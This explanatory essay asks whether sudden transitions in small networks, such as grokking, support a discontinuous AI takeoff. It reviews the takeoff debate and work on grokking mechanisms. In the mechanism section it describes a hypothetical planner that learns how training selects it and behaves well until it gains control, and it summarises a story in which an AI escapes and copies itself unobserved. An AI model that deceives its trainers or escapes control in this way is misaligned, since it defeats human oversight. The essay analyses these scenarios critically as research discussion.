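# Whether sudden transitions in small neural networks are evidence for a discontinuous AI takeoff

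## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Small neural networks sometimes improve abruptly at a task. A network may fail on new examples for thousands of rounds of training and then, within a comparatively short stretch, answer nearly all of them correctly. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence treat such transitions as a sign that AI as a whole could go from modest to overwhelming ability in a single leap. Others answer that many small jumps average out, or that a jump during one network's training is not comparable to a sudden change in the world. The terms in this dispute come partly from machine learning and partly from forecasting, and both sides borrow "phase transition" from physics.

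### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that the network picks up patterns from examples through a training procedure that adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Nobody writes the rules for the task by hand. The weights and a few similar learned numbers are the network's parameters. A small research network may have a few thousand parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

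The loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1.

In one training step, the procedure computes the loss on a small batch of examples and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the move. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, which takes 100 steps if there are 10,000 examples in batches of 100. A training run is the whole process, from random weights to a finished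 model.

A large enough network can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them proves little. Researchers therefore also score the network on held-out test data, which are examples not used in training. A network has generalised if it does well on both sets, and overfitted if it does well only on the training set.

Three results come up most often in arguments about takeoff:

- Grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described in *Grokking*, is the pattern in which a network reaches, in the words of Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, "perfect or near-perfect accuracy" on held-out data long after it has done so on its training data.
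- In double descent, the error on test data falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again.
- The onset of in-context learning is a stretch in the training of a language model during which it becomes much better at using earlier text in the prompt to predict later text, an ability that it then exercises with no change to its weights.

Scaling laws are some evidence against a discontinuous takeoff, since they describe smooth improvement. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss of finished models to their size, their data or the computation ("compute") used to train them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the usual form as a power law. For the number of parameters *N*, the simplest version is *L* = *aN*^(−α), where *L* is the loss and *a* and α are constants. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times the parameters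 would have about 79% of the loss, and another tenfold increase would reduce the loss by the same proportion.

Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though they stress that it is an empirical regularity and could break down beyond the range tested. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* cautions that the exponent can change with how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of fits with too little freedom. A smooth loss also doesn't guarantee that each skill improves smoothly because, according to Bengio and colleagues, specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance rises steadily.

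### Fast takeoff and discontinuous takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into slow, medium and fast. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an essay that reviews the terms, he sorted them by the real-world time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI, so a fast takeoff is a short one. In a discontinuous takeoff, a single system leaps well above the trend set by its predecessors.

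A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. That takeoff is fast but continuous. A discontinuous takeoff could also conceivably be slow overall. One invention could deliver decades of progress overnight and leave AI at around human level, after which further gains might come slowly for a generation.

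Much of the literature blurs this distinction because "slow takeoff" came to mean a smooth one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* traces this usage to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and objects that a smooth takeoff could well be faster in calendar time than a sudden one, because weaker AI that is already useful can speed up work on its successors.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a slow takeoff in this sense. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, quotes his test for it, which is that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.) World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth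 of about 19% a year, far above past rates, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The four years must be over before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the test couldn't distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one, because any four years that end in a one-year doubling also contain a doubling.

Christiano's test concerns economic output, while the research group AI Impacts uses a measure that applies to any quantity with a historical record. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the trend was two units a year, and a new invention reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken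 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those above 100 years large. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend.

Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, the discontinuity is zero if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of a thing, since going from no scooters in the world to one would count as infinitely many years of progress.

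The measured size of a discontinuity depends strongly on the shape assumed for the past trend and on the quantity measured. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per unit of cost.

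AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) identifies a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a little over five years of progress, which is below the group's ten-year threshold. The same page discusses the idea that AI might improve AI, with each generation speeding up the next. Such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, but people living through it might find it hard to notice the difference.

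### Four axes

How steep a curve is depends on the quantity on its horizontal axis. Writers on AI takeoff switch between four kinds of plot, often without saying so.

| Axis | What people plot | What would count as sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within one training run | The loss or test score of a single network as it trains | The network fails at a task and, a small fraction of the run later, succeeds |
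| Size across models | The scores of separate finished models, ordered by parameters, data or compute | One model scores near chance and a slightly larger one scores far above it |
| Calendar time across the frontier | The best result that any existing AI system achieves at each date | One new system delivers many years of progress at the previous rate |
| Effects on the world | Economic output, military power or some other consequence of AI, by date | Growth goes from a few per cent a year to 100% with little in between |

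The dispute is about whether suddenness over training steps is evidence for suddenness along any of the other axes.

Abrupt changes during training are easy to confuse with abrupt changes as networks get larger. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) mentions in a single sentence that new abilities can appear abruptly when a network is made larger and when it trains for longer. Both claims have support in the literature, but from different kinds of experiment. Researchers study the effect of training time by following one network through its run, and the effect of size by training many networks of different sizes separately and comparing them afterward.

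Converting training progress or model size into calendar time requires further facts. Bengio and colleagues say the first and largest stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months. A transition that occupied 1% of a three-month run would therefore last about a day. They also report that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If an ability appeared only when compute rose by a factor of five, developers following that trend would take about a year to reach it, however steep the rise looked on a plot against model size. How abrupt the change would seem to people outside the laboratory also depends on when developers release their models and what else those models can already do.

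Nor does the pace of change at the frontier automatically carry over to the world. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test, because a small sector barely affects world output until shortly before it dominates it. Suppose AI accounts for one part in 2,000 of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 3% in the first year, 7% in the second and 43% in the third, and nearly quadruples in the fourth. Output more than doubles in a single year without first doubling over four years, even though the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout.

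Law and custom can also hide progress by keeping output flat while ability at the frontier rises. In the debate that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, argued that regulators may keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Freezing water is the standard example of a phase transition, and it illustrates all three ways people use the term.

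Physicists define a phase transition as a point where some property of a substance is non-analytic, meaning that it jumps, kinks or is otherwise not perfectly smooth as the temperature or some other condition changes. They derive such properties from the free energy, *F* = −*kT* ln *Z*, where *T* is the temperature, *k* is a constant, and *Z* is the sum of e^(−*E*/*kT*) over every state the molecules can take up, *E* being the energy of that state. In a simplified model with finitely many states, the sum and its logarithm are smooth at every temperature above absolute zero. A true kink can appear only in the limit of infinitely many molecules. A glass of water holds about 10^25, so many that no instrument could detect the slight rounding of the transition at 0 °C. A neural network has finitely many weights and trains in finitely many steps, so the strict definition can apply to it only in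 an idealised limit.

In machine learning, "phase transition" usually describes an S-shaped curve, with a flat stretch, a steep rise and another flat stretch. "Phase change" is a safer name for this. The corresponding plot for water would show how much of a tray has turned to ice after each minute in the freezer. The textbook S-curve, 1/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t*−*t*₀))), is smooth and climbs from 10% to 90% of its height over a span of about 4.4/*r*. Whether it looks abrupt depends on how much of the axis is shown. A rise that takes 2,000 training steps fills half of a 4,000-step plot but looks vertical on a million-step plot. A change that is sharp along one axis can also be gradual along another. Water freezes at a sharply defined temperature, but a tray of it may take hours to freeze.

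Forecasters use "phase transition" for a break in a trend. For example, water's volume changes by a small fraction of one per cent as it cools from room temperature to 0 °C, then increases by about 9% when it freezes. Someone who had only the earlier measurements would have no reason to expect that increase. The term in this sense requires only that extrapolation fails, and the physical process behind the break can be arbitrarily gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses the term this way when it calls the step from chimpanzees to humans a "near-instant phase transition". The essay gives the length of that step as about seven million years, which is short only compared with the hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution before it.

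## How have these results been used in arguments about takeoff?

The argument for a discontinuous takeoff predates the discovery of grokking, and its best-known evidence comes from biology. Writers who cite sudden transitions in neural networks often also rely on that older argument.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans became far more capable than any earlier animal within a few million years of their ancestors' split from those of chimpanzees. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what this implies for AI. Yudkowsky reasoned that natural selection adds genes slowly, so a small number of changes to an ape's brain must have made it capable in many new fields at once. Selection favoured brains that could chip handaxes and outwit rivals, and the same brains later proved able to do nuclear physics. Chimpanzees, as he put it, have at least 95% of humans' "brain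 tech" but less than 10% of their effect on the environment. If intelligence works like this, a modest design change could also give AI developers a vastly more capable system.

Christiano had answered this argument in 2018, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on the reply, quotes. He wrote that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but evolution did not make these changes because they would have brought the individual animal little benefit. When circumstances changed and such abilities became beneficial, they improved quickly. In this account, evolution makes continuous progress on whatever it is selecting for at the time and can make very abrupt progress on everything else. AI developers are trying to make their systems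 useful all along, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

He added in parentheses that similar shifts often do happen during training by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, but not to the machine-learning community as a whole. Much of the later dispute about grokking concerns this remark.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes the reply as plausible but far from conclusive. One doubt is about why chimpanzees have so little culture. The essay gives a 45% chance that the main reason is the one Christiano needs, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. It gives a 40% chance that culture is of little use to animals without near-human thinking and social skills, and a 15% chance that cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire. If culture is of little use until other skills are in place, its value could rise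 sharply even under steady selection. For example, if each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, it takes an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts for somebody to get it wrong. That is 10 attempts when *p* is 90% and 20 when *p* is 95%, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill lasts on average.

The essay also gives reasons to doubt that developers will avoid evolution's oversights. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers today design only the outline of a network and leave the details to training, usually on whatever task is easiest to measure, in the hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work. Such training could miss an important ability for the same reasons that evolution did, and develop it only late.

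A separate objection is that evolution is at least weak evidence for jumps. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, evolution moves through the space of possible designs in small steps, so a rapid gain in ability means that it went over something like a cliff. A search that always heads in the steepest direction seems more likely to meet cliffs than one that wanders. A commenter replied that, on Christiano's view, evolution was wandering with respect to general intelligence until very late. Progress after that point could have been continuous, and fast only by evolutionary standards. The commenter concluded that human evolution provides little evidence about AI in either direction.

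*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* goes further and attributes the human jump to causes specific to evolution. One possible cause is that culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. An animal's brain may take billions of learning steps in a lifetime, while evolution takes one per generation, but nearly everything the animal learns is lost when it dies. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so they can't get a gain of that size by starting to do so.

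Yudkowsky complains that replies like these explain away the one clear precedent and then treat smooth progress as the default. He argued that small differences in a design can produce enormous differences in its effects, especially where the output feeds back into the input. His example was a nuclear pile in which each neutron causes an average of *k* further neutrons. After 10,000 rounds, the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000 if *k* = 0.999 and risen by about the same factor if *k* = 1.001. He also pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, which added little to existing techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky was overestimating how far a later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, had departed from the trend.

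The human case shows that a modest change in design can matter enormously. But a single case can't show how often developers looking for such changes would find one with a large effect before finding any with smaller effects.

### What the leading advocates cite

The best-known arguments for a sudden takeoff do not rely on grokking, double descent or the onset of in-context learning. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky responded to a request for historical examples with humans and chimpanzees (twice), fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. None of these is a transition during a training run. He also said that many abilities seemed to appear at once between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, but that compares two finished models.

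His view of gradient descent gives some reason to expect smoother progress from it. He described current networks as absorbing huge numbers of shallow, overlapping patterns, and accepted that this might produce more intermediate stages than evolution did. He feared a jump when AI research reached some deeper and more general way of thinking, which he believed these networks had not yet found.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares introduced the usual name for the feared event, the "sharp left turn". He expects that some team's AI will eventually generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and will threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He expects the methods that had kept it under control to fail at the same time. His evidence is again the human case. Using machines, humans far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight,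 so their arrival put a sharp kink in curves that had been rising slowly.

Soares also explains why many abilities might arrive together. He argues that different training tasks involve the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as different problems about bags of apples all follow the laws of arithmetic. A system that learns this shared structure can use it across those tasks. This resembles a small network switching from memorised answers to a general rule, but Soares does not appeal to such experiments. His argument also does not require the AI to rewrite itself, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

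A later attempt to define the sharp left turn more precisely made suddenness optional. In that version, the danger requires that abilities spread to many new fields, that existing safety methods fail and that people do not intervene in time. A rapid transition would make matters worse, and could happen if many skills had been improving steadily while one missing skill held them all back. For example, a system might suddenly realize that it is an AI in training and use its existing knowledge in new ways. This possible cause of a jump was suggested without experimental evidence. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also uses a comparison with evolution to give reasons for both reassurance and concern.

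### The argument by analogy

Less prominent writers have cited grokking directly. One short case for an abrupt takeoff uses it as evidence that the ability to generalise is "lumpy", meaning that a lot of effort sometimes yields little progress and a little effort sometimes yields a lot. On this argument, takeoff begins once machines generalise well enough, so a small further input could carry AI across that threshold. Its examples of lumpiness within a single field are people's sudden insights, AlphaGo Zero (a version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself) and grokking. Its evidence that one improvement can help in every field at once is again the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

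The argument can be set out as follows.

1. Small neural networks sometimes go from failing on nearly all new examples to succeeding on nearly all of them within a limited part of training.
2. They do so because they have acquired a general method, which works on many examples at once.
3. AI research acquires general methods in a similarly abrupt way, so that a small additional effort can produce a large gain in the general ability of the best systems. *The argument depends on this premise.*
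4. A large enough gain in general ability would take AI from modest to overwhelming power.
5. AI as a whole may therefore make such a leap.

Critics disputed the evidence that neural networks improve suddenly. One wrote that grokking looks more sudden than it is because the usual plots have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and that many apparent leaps by language models come from coarse scoring. Even if grokking were instantaneous, anyone using it to argue for a discontinuous takeoff would still need a reason to think that a research field behaves like a network in training.

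A training run and the work of AI researchers are similar in some ways. Both search through a vast number of designs, guided by results, and in both a general method may need several parts in place before any of them helps. But they also differ considerably. A training run follows one path toward a single goal, while thousands of researchers follow many paths at once, copy one another's partial successes and release products that work only moderately well. Christiano expects smooth progress because a slightly worse version of a technology is generally easier to build than the full version, so somebody usually builds the worse one first.

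Grokking is also narrow. In a typical experiment, the network learns one small piece of arithmetic, chosen by the researchers, and reaches 100% accuracy on it. Nothing in the result suggests that the network has become better at anything else. The evidence that one improvement could raise performance in every field comes from the human case, and grokking adds little to it.

### The argument from mechanism

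Another argument is that something dangerous could form abruptly inside a single powerful network during training. This argument doesn't rely on comparing a network to a research field.

The reasoning starts from an explanation of grokking. A network can memorise its training examples through many small changes, each of which lowers the loss a little. A circuit, meaning a group of components that together carry out one computation, may be useless until several of its parts work together, so memorisation comes first. Once further memorisation barely lowers the loss, regularisation (a mild pressure towards simpler solutions, such as those with smaller weights) begins to favour a general circuit that gives the same answers more simply. The network then drops its memorised answers and starts to succeed on new examples.

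Now suppose that developers train a network by rewarding successful actions in a complicated environment, and that it memorises a very long list of good responses. A circuit that notices regularities and makes plans could replace part of the list. The exchange simplifies the network wherever

*C*(responses) > *C*(planner) + *C*(rule),

where *C* is complexity and the rule specifies the situations in which the planner takes over. If the responses cost 10,000 units, the planner 3,000 and the rule 500, the exchange saves 6,500. Once the planner exists, extending it to another set of situations costs only another rule, so its share of the network's behaviour could grow quickly.

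Researchers call such a planner a mesa-optimiser. Training selects it because it earns reward in the situations that come up during training, so its aims in other situations are largely unconstrained. How much this matters depends on how good the planner is. If it barely outperforms what it replaces, competition from other circuits prevents it from using capacity on anything but the task. If it is far better, it may have spare capacity, work out how training selects it and behave well until it has more control. The argument uses grokking to explain why such a planner would appear suddenly, and again uses human evolution to explain why its advantage would be large. Humans may be close to the least intelligent species that could accumulate culture, yet they far surpassed every other animal.

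A researcher who knew the grokking literature replied that the experiments do not supply this mechanism, because the set-ups that produce grokking and double descent differ in important ways from the training of large language models. The researcher granted that the experiments hint at a more general pattern, in which simple solutions that generalise often exist but need many components to work together, and training tends to favour them once there is enough data. On that reading, a planning circuit could form late and quickly, but the grokking results do not provide an estimate of how likely that is in a large model.

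The pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned the same idea into fiction in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). In the story, a researcher at a large technology company starts a routine training run and goes out for the evening. Overnight, the system "suddenly groks a set of tasks" on which its training loss was already zero, and it comes to represent itself as an agent in the world. It then breaks out of its computer and copies itself elsewhere. Nobody is watching the graphs, which would have shown only a little bump because they average over so many tasks. One reader objected that any other sudden gain in ability would have served the plot as well. The story shows how an averaged curve could hide an important change, but it is not evidence that training produces such changes.

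In numbered form, the argument from mechanism is this.

1. During training, a circuit that carries out a general method can displace memorised responses within a short stretch.
2. Planning is a general method of this kind, and for a complicated enough environment it is simpler than a list of responses.
3. The first effective planning circuit would be far more capable than whatever it replaced, over a wide range of real tasks. *The argument depends on this premise.*
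4. Developers would not notice the change, or would not act on it, before the system could do serious harm.
5. A single training run could therefore turn a harmless system into a very dangerous one.

Grokking experiments support the first premise for small networks but have little bearing on the third. In those experiments, the general circuit does as well as memorised answers on the training data and does better only on new examples of the same problem. For the third premise to hold, the system would have to be poor at planning until late in its training but already have most of the other skills it needed. That combination is less likely if developers have already built and used weaker planners, because the new circuit would then replace something that already worked reasonably well.

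By 2026 Gwern was proposing to induce grokking deliberately on a large scale, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Gwern suggests that language models make baffling mistakes because they settle into solutions based on memorisation and shortcuts. The remedy would be to reverse normal practice and train an enormous model, perhaps with 100 trillion parameters, on only about 100 million words. Developers would repeatedly raise and lower the training step size, so that the large steps knocked the network out of its memorised solution. Because the data would be as varied as possible, the model should learn many skills at about the same time, after a long period with no visible progress on new examples.

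In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke finds the plan worth trying but points out that such a run would look like a failure until the moment it succeeded. He cites an estimate by the AI model Fable that the attempt would cost $3 billion to $10 billion. As evidence against the plan, he mentions that BabyLM, an annual contest to train good language models on small datasets, has run for four years without producing a leap in generalisation, and that an experiment training a nine-billion-parameter model on limited data saw no big jump. He expects Gwern to answer that these models were much too small.

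If the plan succeeded, the argument from mechanism would be much more relevant to frontier models, since a single run would improve many abilities together. But the plan is still a conjecture. Gwern concedes that grokking a full-size language model in the ordinary way would be impossibly expensive, and also notes that known transitions in language models barely change the training loss. Gwern's example is the formation of induction heads, which are circuits that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it. A success also might not surprise the world, because Gwern recommends testing the method first on arithmetic and image recognition. Gwern presents the plan mainly as a way to make AI more reliable, and argues that better generalisation would make such systems easier to align with human values.

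### The argument from unpredictability

People have also used grokking to make a more modest argument about how far to trust forecasts based on trends. A machine-learning researcher made this argument in 2022, starting from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*. Anderson argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. The researcher called any such change "emergence" and reserved "phase transition" for the sharp ones.

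The case rests on four episodes:

- Cheap storage made it practical to learn from large datasets. A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, though the idea dated from 1949.
- More computing power let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods, which work better when data and computation are scarce.
- GPT-2 and GPT-3 could perform new tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them specifically to do so. Among models of the GPT-3 type, a standard score for translation rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters.
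- In grokking, a network had perfect accuracy on its training data after 1,000 steps, began to improve markedly on new data at around 100,000, and was almost perfect on it by one million.

The researcher dated these episodes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. The gaps between them are 20 years, five years and one year, which suggests that surprises are becoming more frequent. Extrapolating this trend would imply that extrapolation itself is becoming less reliable, because trends are breaking more often. The researcher acknowledged that selection and recency bias probably affected the list, but offered to bet on further transitions.

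Grokking does not belong in that series of dates. The first two episodes changed what the field could do in practice, and the third is a comparison of models of different sizes. Grokking is a pattern in the training of one small network, and its date, 2021, is when researchers reported it, not when the best AI systems improved. Without it, the list has only three dates, and the two gaps between them are too few to establish an acceleration.

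The argument in its general form does not need the acceleration:

1. A forecast of gradual progress from past trends is reliable only if the trends continue.
2. Grokking and similar results show that more training or larger scale can bring abilities that earlier measurements gave no sign of.
3. Breaks of this kind also occur in the overall ability of the best AI systems, and can be large enough to matter for takeoff. *The argument depends on this premise.*
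4. A smooth record so far is therefore weak evidence against a discontinuous takeoff.

This conclusion is easier to defend than the other two because it lowers confidence in a forecast of smooth progress without predicting a leap. Progress could also fall below the trend. In the 2022 argument, the author thought that machine-learning researchers put about 95% of their weight on measured trends and 5% on more philosophical reasoning. The author recommended a more even split, but did not claim that a sudden takeoff was coming. A reader objected that the examples show only that transitions are hard to predict, not that philosophical reasoning predicts them any better. The author replied that the two approaches have different strengths and neither is superior.

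Unlike its counterparts in the other two arguments, the third premise can be checked directly against the available record of the best AI systems. Surprising individual abilities are not enough to establish it. If a model learns thousands of skills at different times, each can appear without warning while the total rises steadily, and a forecaster who followed only the total would have been right.

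## How sudden is grokking?

Grokking looks abrupt in a network's answers to new questions but much more gradual in its weights. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers learning arithmetic.

### The first report

Power and colleagues gave networks partly filled tables of an operation, such as addition or division, and tested them on the empty squares. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn only from the equations that 5 comes between 4 and 6. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, since nothing can be divided by zero, and the network trained on half of them.

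The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters. In this run, it improved on new data only between about step 100,000 and step one million, long after it had mastered its training data. At the experiments' usual batch size of 512 equations, a million steps would go through the training set about 110,000 times.

Power and colleagues set up that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They switched off weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which they used in most of their experiments. The delay was also typical only of training sets barely large enough for a network to generalise at all. With larger sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time.

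### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 50 + 100 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. Each epoch was a single training step on all of these pairs. The researchers trained the network for 40,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1, which at their step size multiplied each weight by 0.999 per epoch. A weight that did nothing to lower the loss would shrink to 37% of its size in 1,000 epochs.

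The network turned addition into rotation:

1. It converts each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* becomes *ak*/113 of a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. It adds the two angles with the identities taught in school trigonometry, such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
3. It compares the result with the angle of every possible answer *c*. The score for *c* is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.
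4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For 50 + 100 at frequency 14, the angle for 50 is 70.1° after removing full turns, and the angle for 100 is 140.2°. The identity gives the cosine of their sum, 210.3°, as 0.34 × (−0.77) − 0.94 × 0.64 = −0.86. The angle for 37 is also 210.3°, so 37 gets the top score.

One frequency is not enough, because some wrong answers come very close. At frequency 14, the answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore used five frequencies, which agree on the right answer and disagree on the wrong ones. With equal weight on each frequency (the network's own weights differed somewhat), the scores would be:

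| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. Deleting every other frequency from the output cut the loss by 70%. Removing the directions that carry the five frequencies instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Four more networks, started from different random weights, learned the same method with different frequencies.

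### Three phases of training

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm the trained network used, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before an abrupt change in behaviour and are causally linked to it.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the output except the five key frequencies and a constant. It falls once the rotation circuit begins to work, even if the rest of the network is still spoiling the final answer.
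- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

These measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
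| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Throughout circuit formation, the network answered the training pairs correctly while relying less and less on memory. It still failed on new pairs because the memorised part of the network produced noise there that drowned out the circuit's correct signal. During cleanup, weight decay removed the memorised part, which was now redundant. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, after the circuit had formed.

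The hidden progress was smoother than the test score, but not perfectly even. The restricted loss curve bends at the start of cleanup, and the embedding and output weights concentrate in a few frequencies much faster during cleanup than before it. Some of the internal change therefore sped up along with the behaviour.

### Why formation accelerates

A circuit's parts depend on one another. For example, converting numbers to angles achieves nothing until a later layer combines the angles. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting weights contain weak fragments of many possible circuits, and that training strengthens the fragments that help a little. While all the parts are weak, improving any one barely lowers the loss, so its gradient is small. As the parts get stronger, each makes the others more useful, so their gradients grow together.

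They offer this as a hypothesis, but a simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths *u*, *v* and *w*, its output is *uvw*, and the correct output is 1. If training reduces ½(1 − *uvw*)², then *u* grows at the rate *vw*(1 − *uvw*), and likewise for the others. If all three start at 0.01, the output takes about 98 units of time to reach 10% of its final value and only about 2 more to reach 90%. With two parts, the times are 3.5 and 2.2. Adding interdependent parts can therefore make the wait much longer while the rise stays about as quick, even though every strength grows continuously from the start.

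In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found the same structure in the sparse parity puzzle. The input is a string of *n* bits, only *k* of which matter, and the answer is whether the number of ones among those *k* is odd or even. With 50 bits and three that matter, there are 19,600 possible triples, and someone who knows two of the three bits still does no better than chance. Networks of many designs nevertheless solved small versions of the puzzle. Their error usually stayed at chance level for a long time, then fell rapidly.

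An analysis by Barak and colleagues shows that when training such a network, the first gradient can already contain a slight difference between the bits that matter and those that do not, which training then amplifies. Their experiments also suggest that the network is not searching at random until it gets lucky, because a random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and they saw no such early success in a million trials. The time a network needed depended mostly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it received.

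For a simplified network whose output is a product of *k* sums, they showed that the gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other sums, as in the calculation above. They proved that when *k* is at least 3 and the input is long, such a network spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of 49% or more. During that time, progress is steady when measured by the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value.

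Most of these parity experiments used fresh examples at every step, so memorisation cannot explain the flat stretch. Grokking appeared when the researchers limited the number of examples and added weight decay. In two of the designs they tested, the error fell steadily from the beginning, with no flat stretch.

Weights that are moving toward a solution may not yet be computing anything useful. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested directly for useful computation in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and graph search, without repeating any example. They then used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. In 16-bit addition, the probes could detect some of the carried digits while the loss was still nearly flat.

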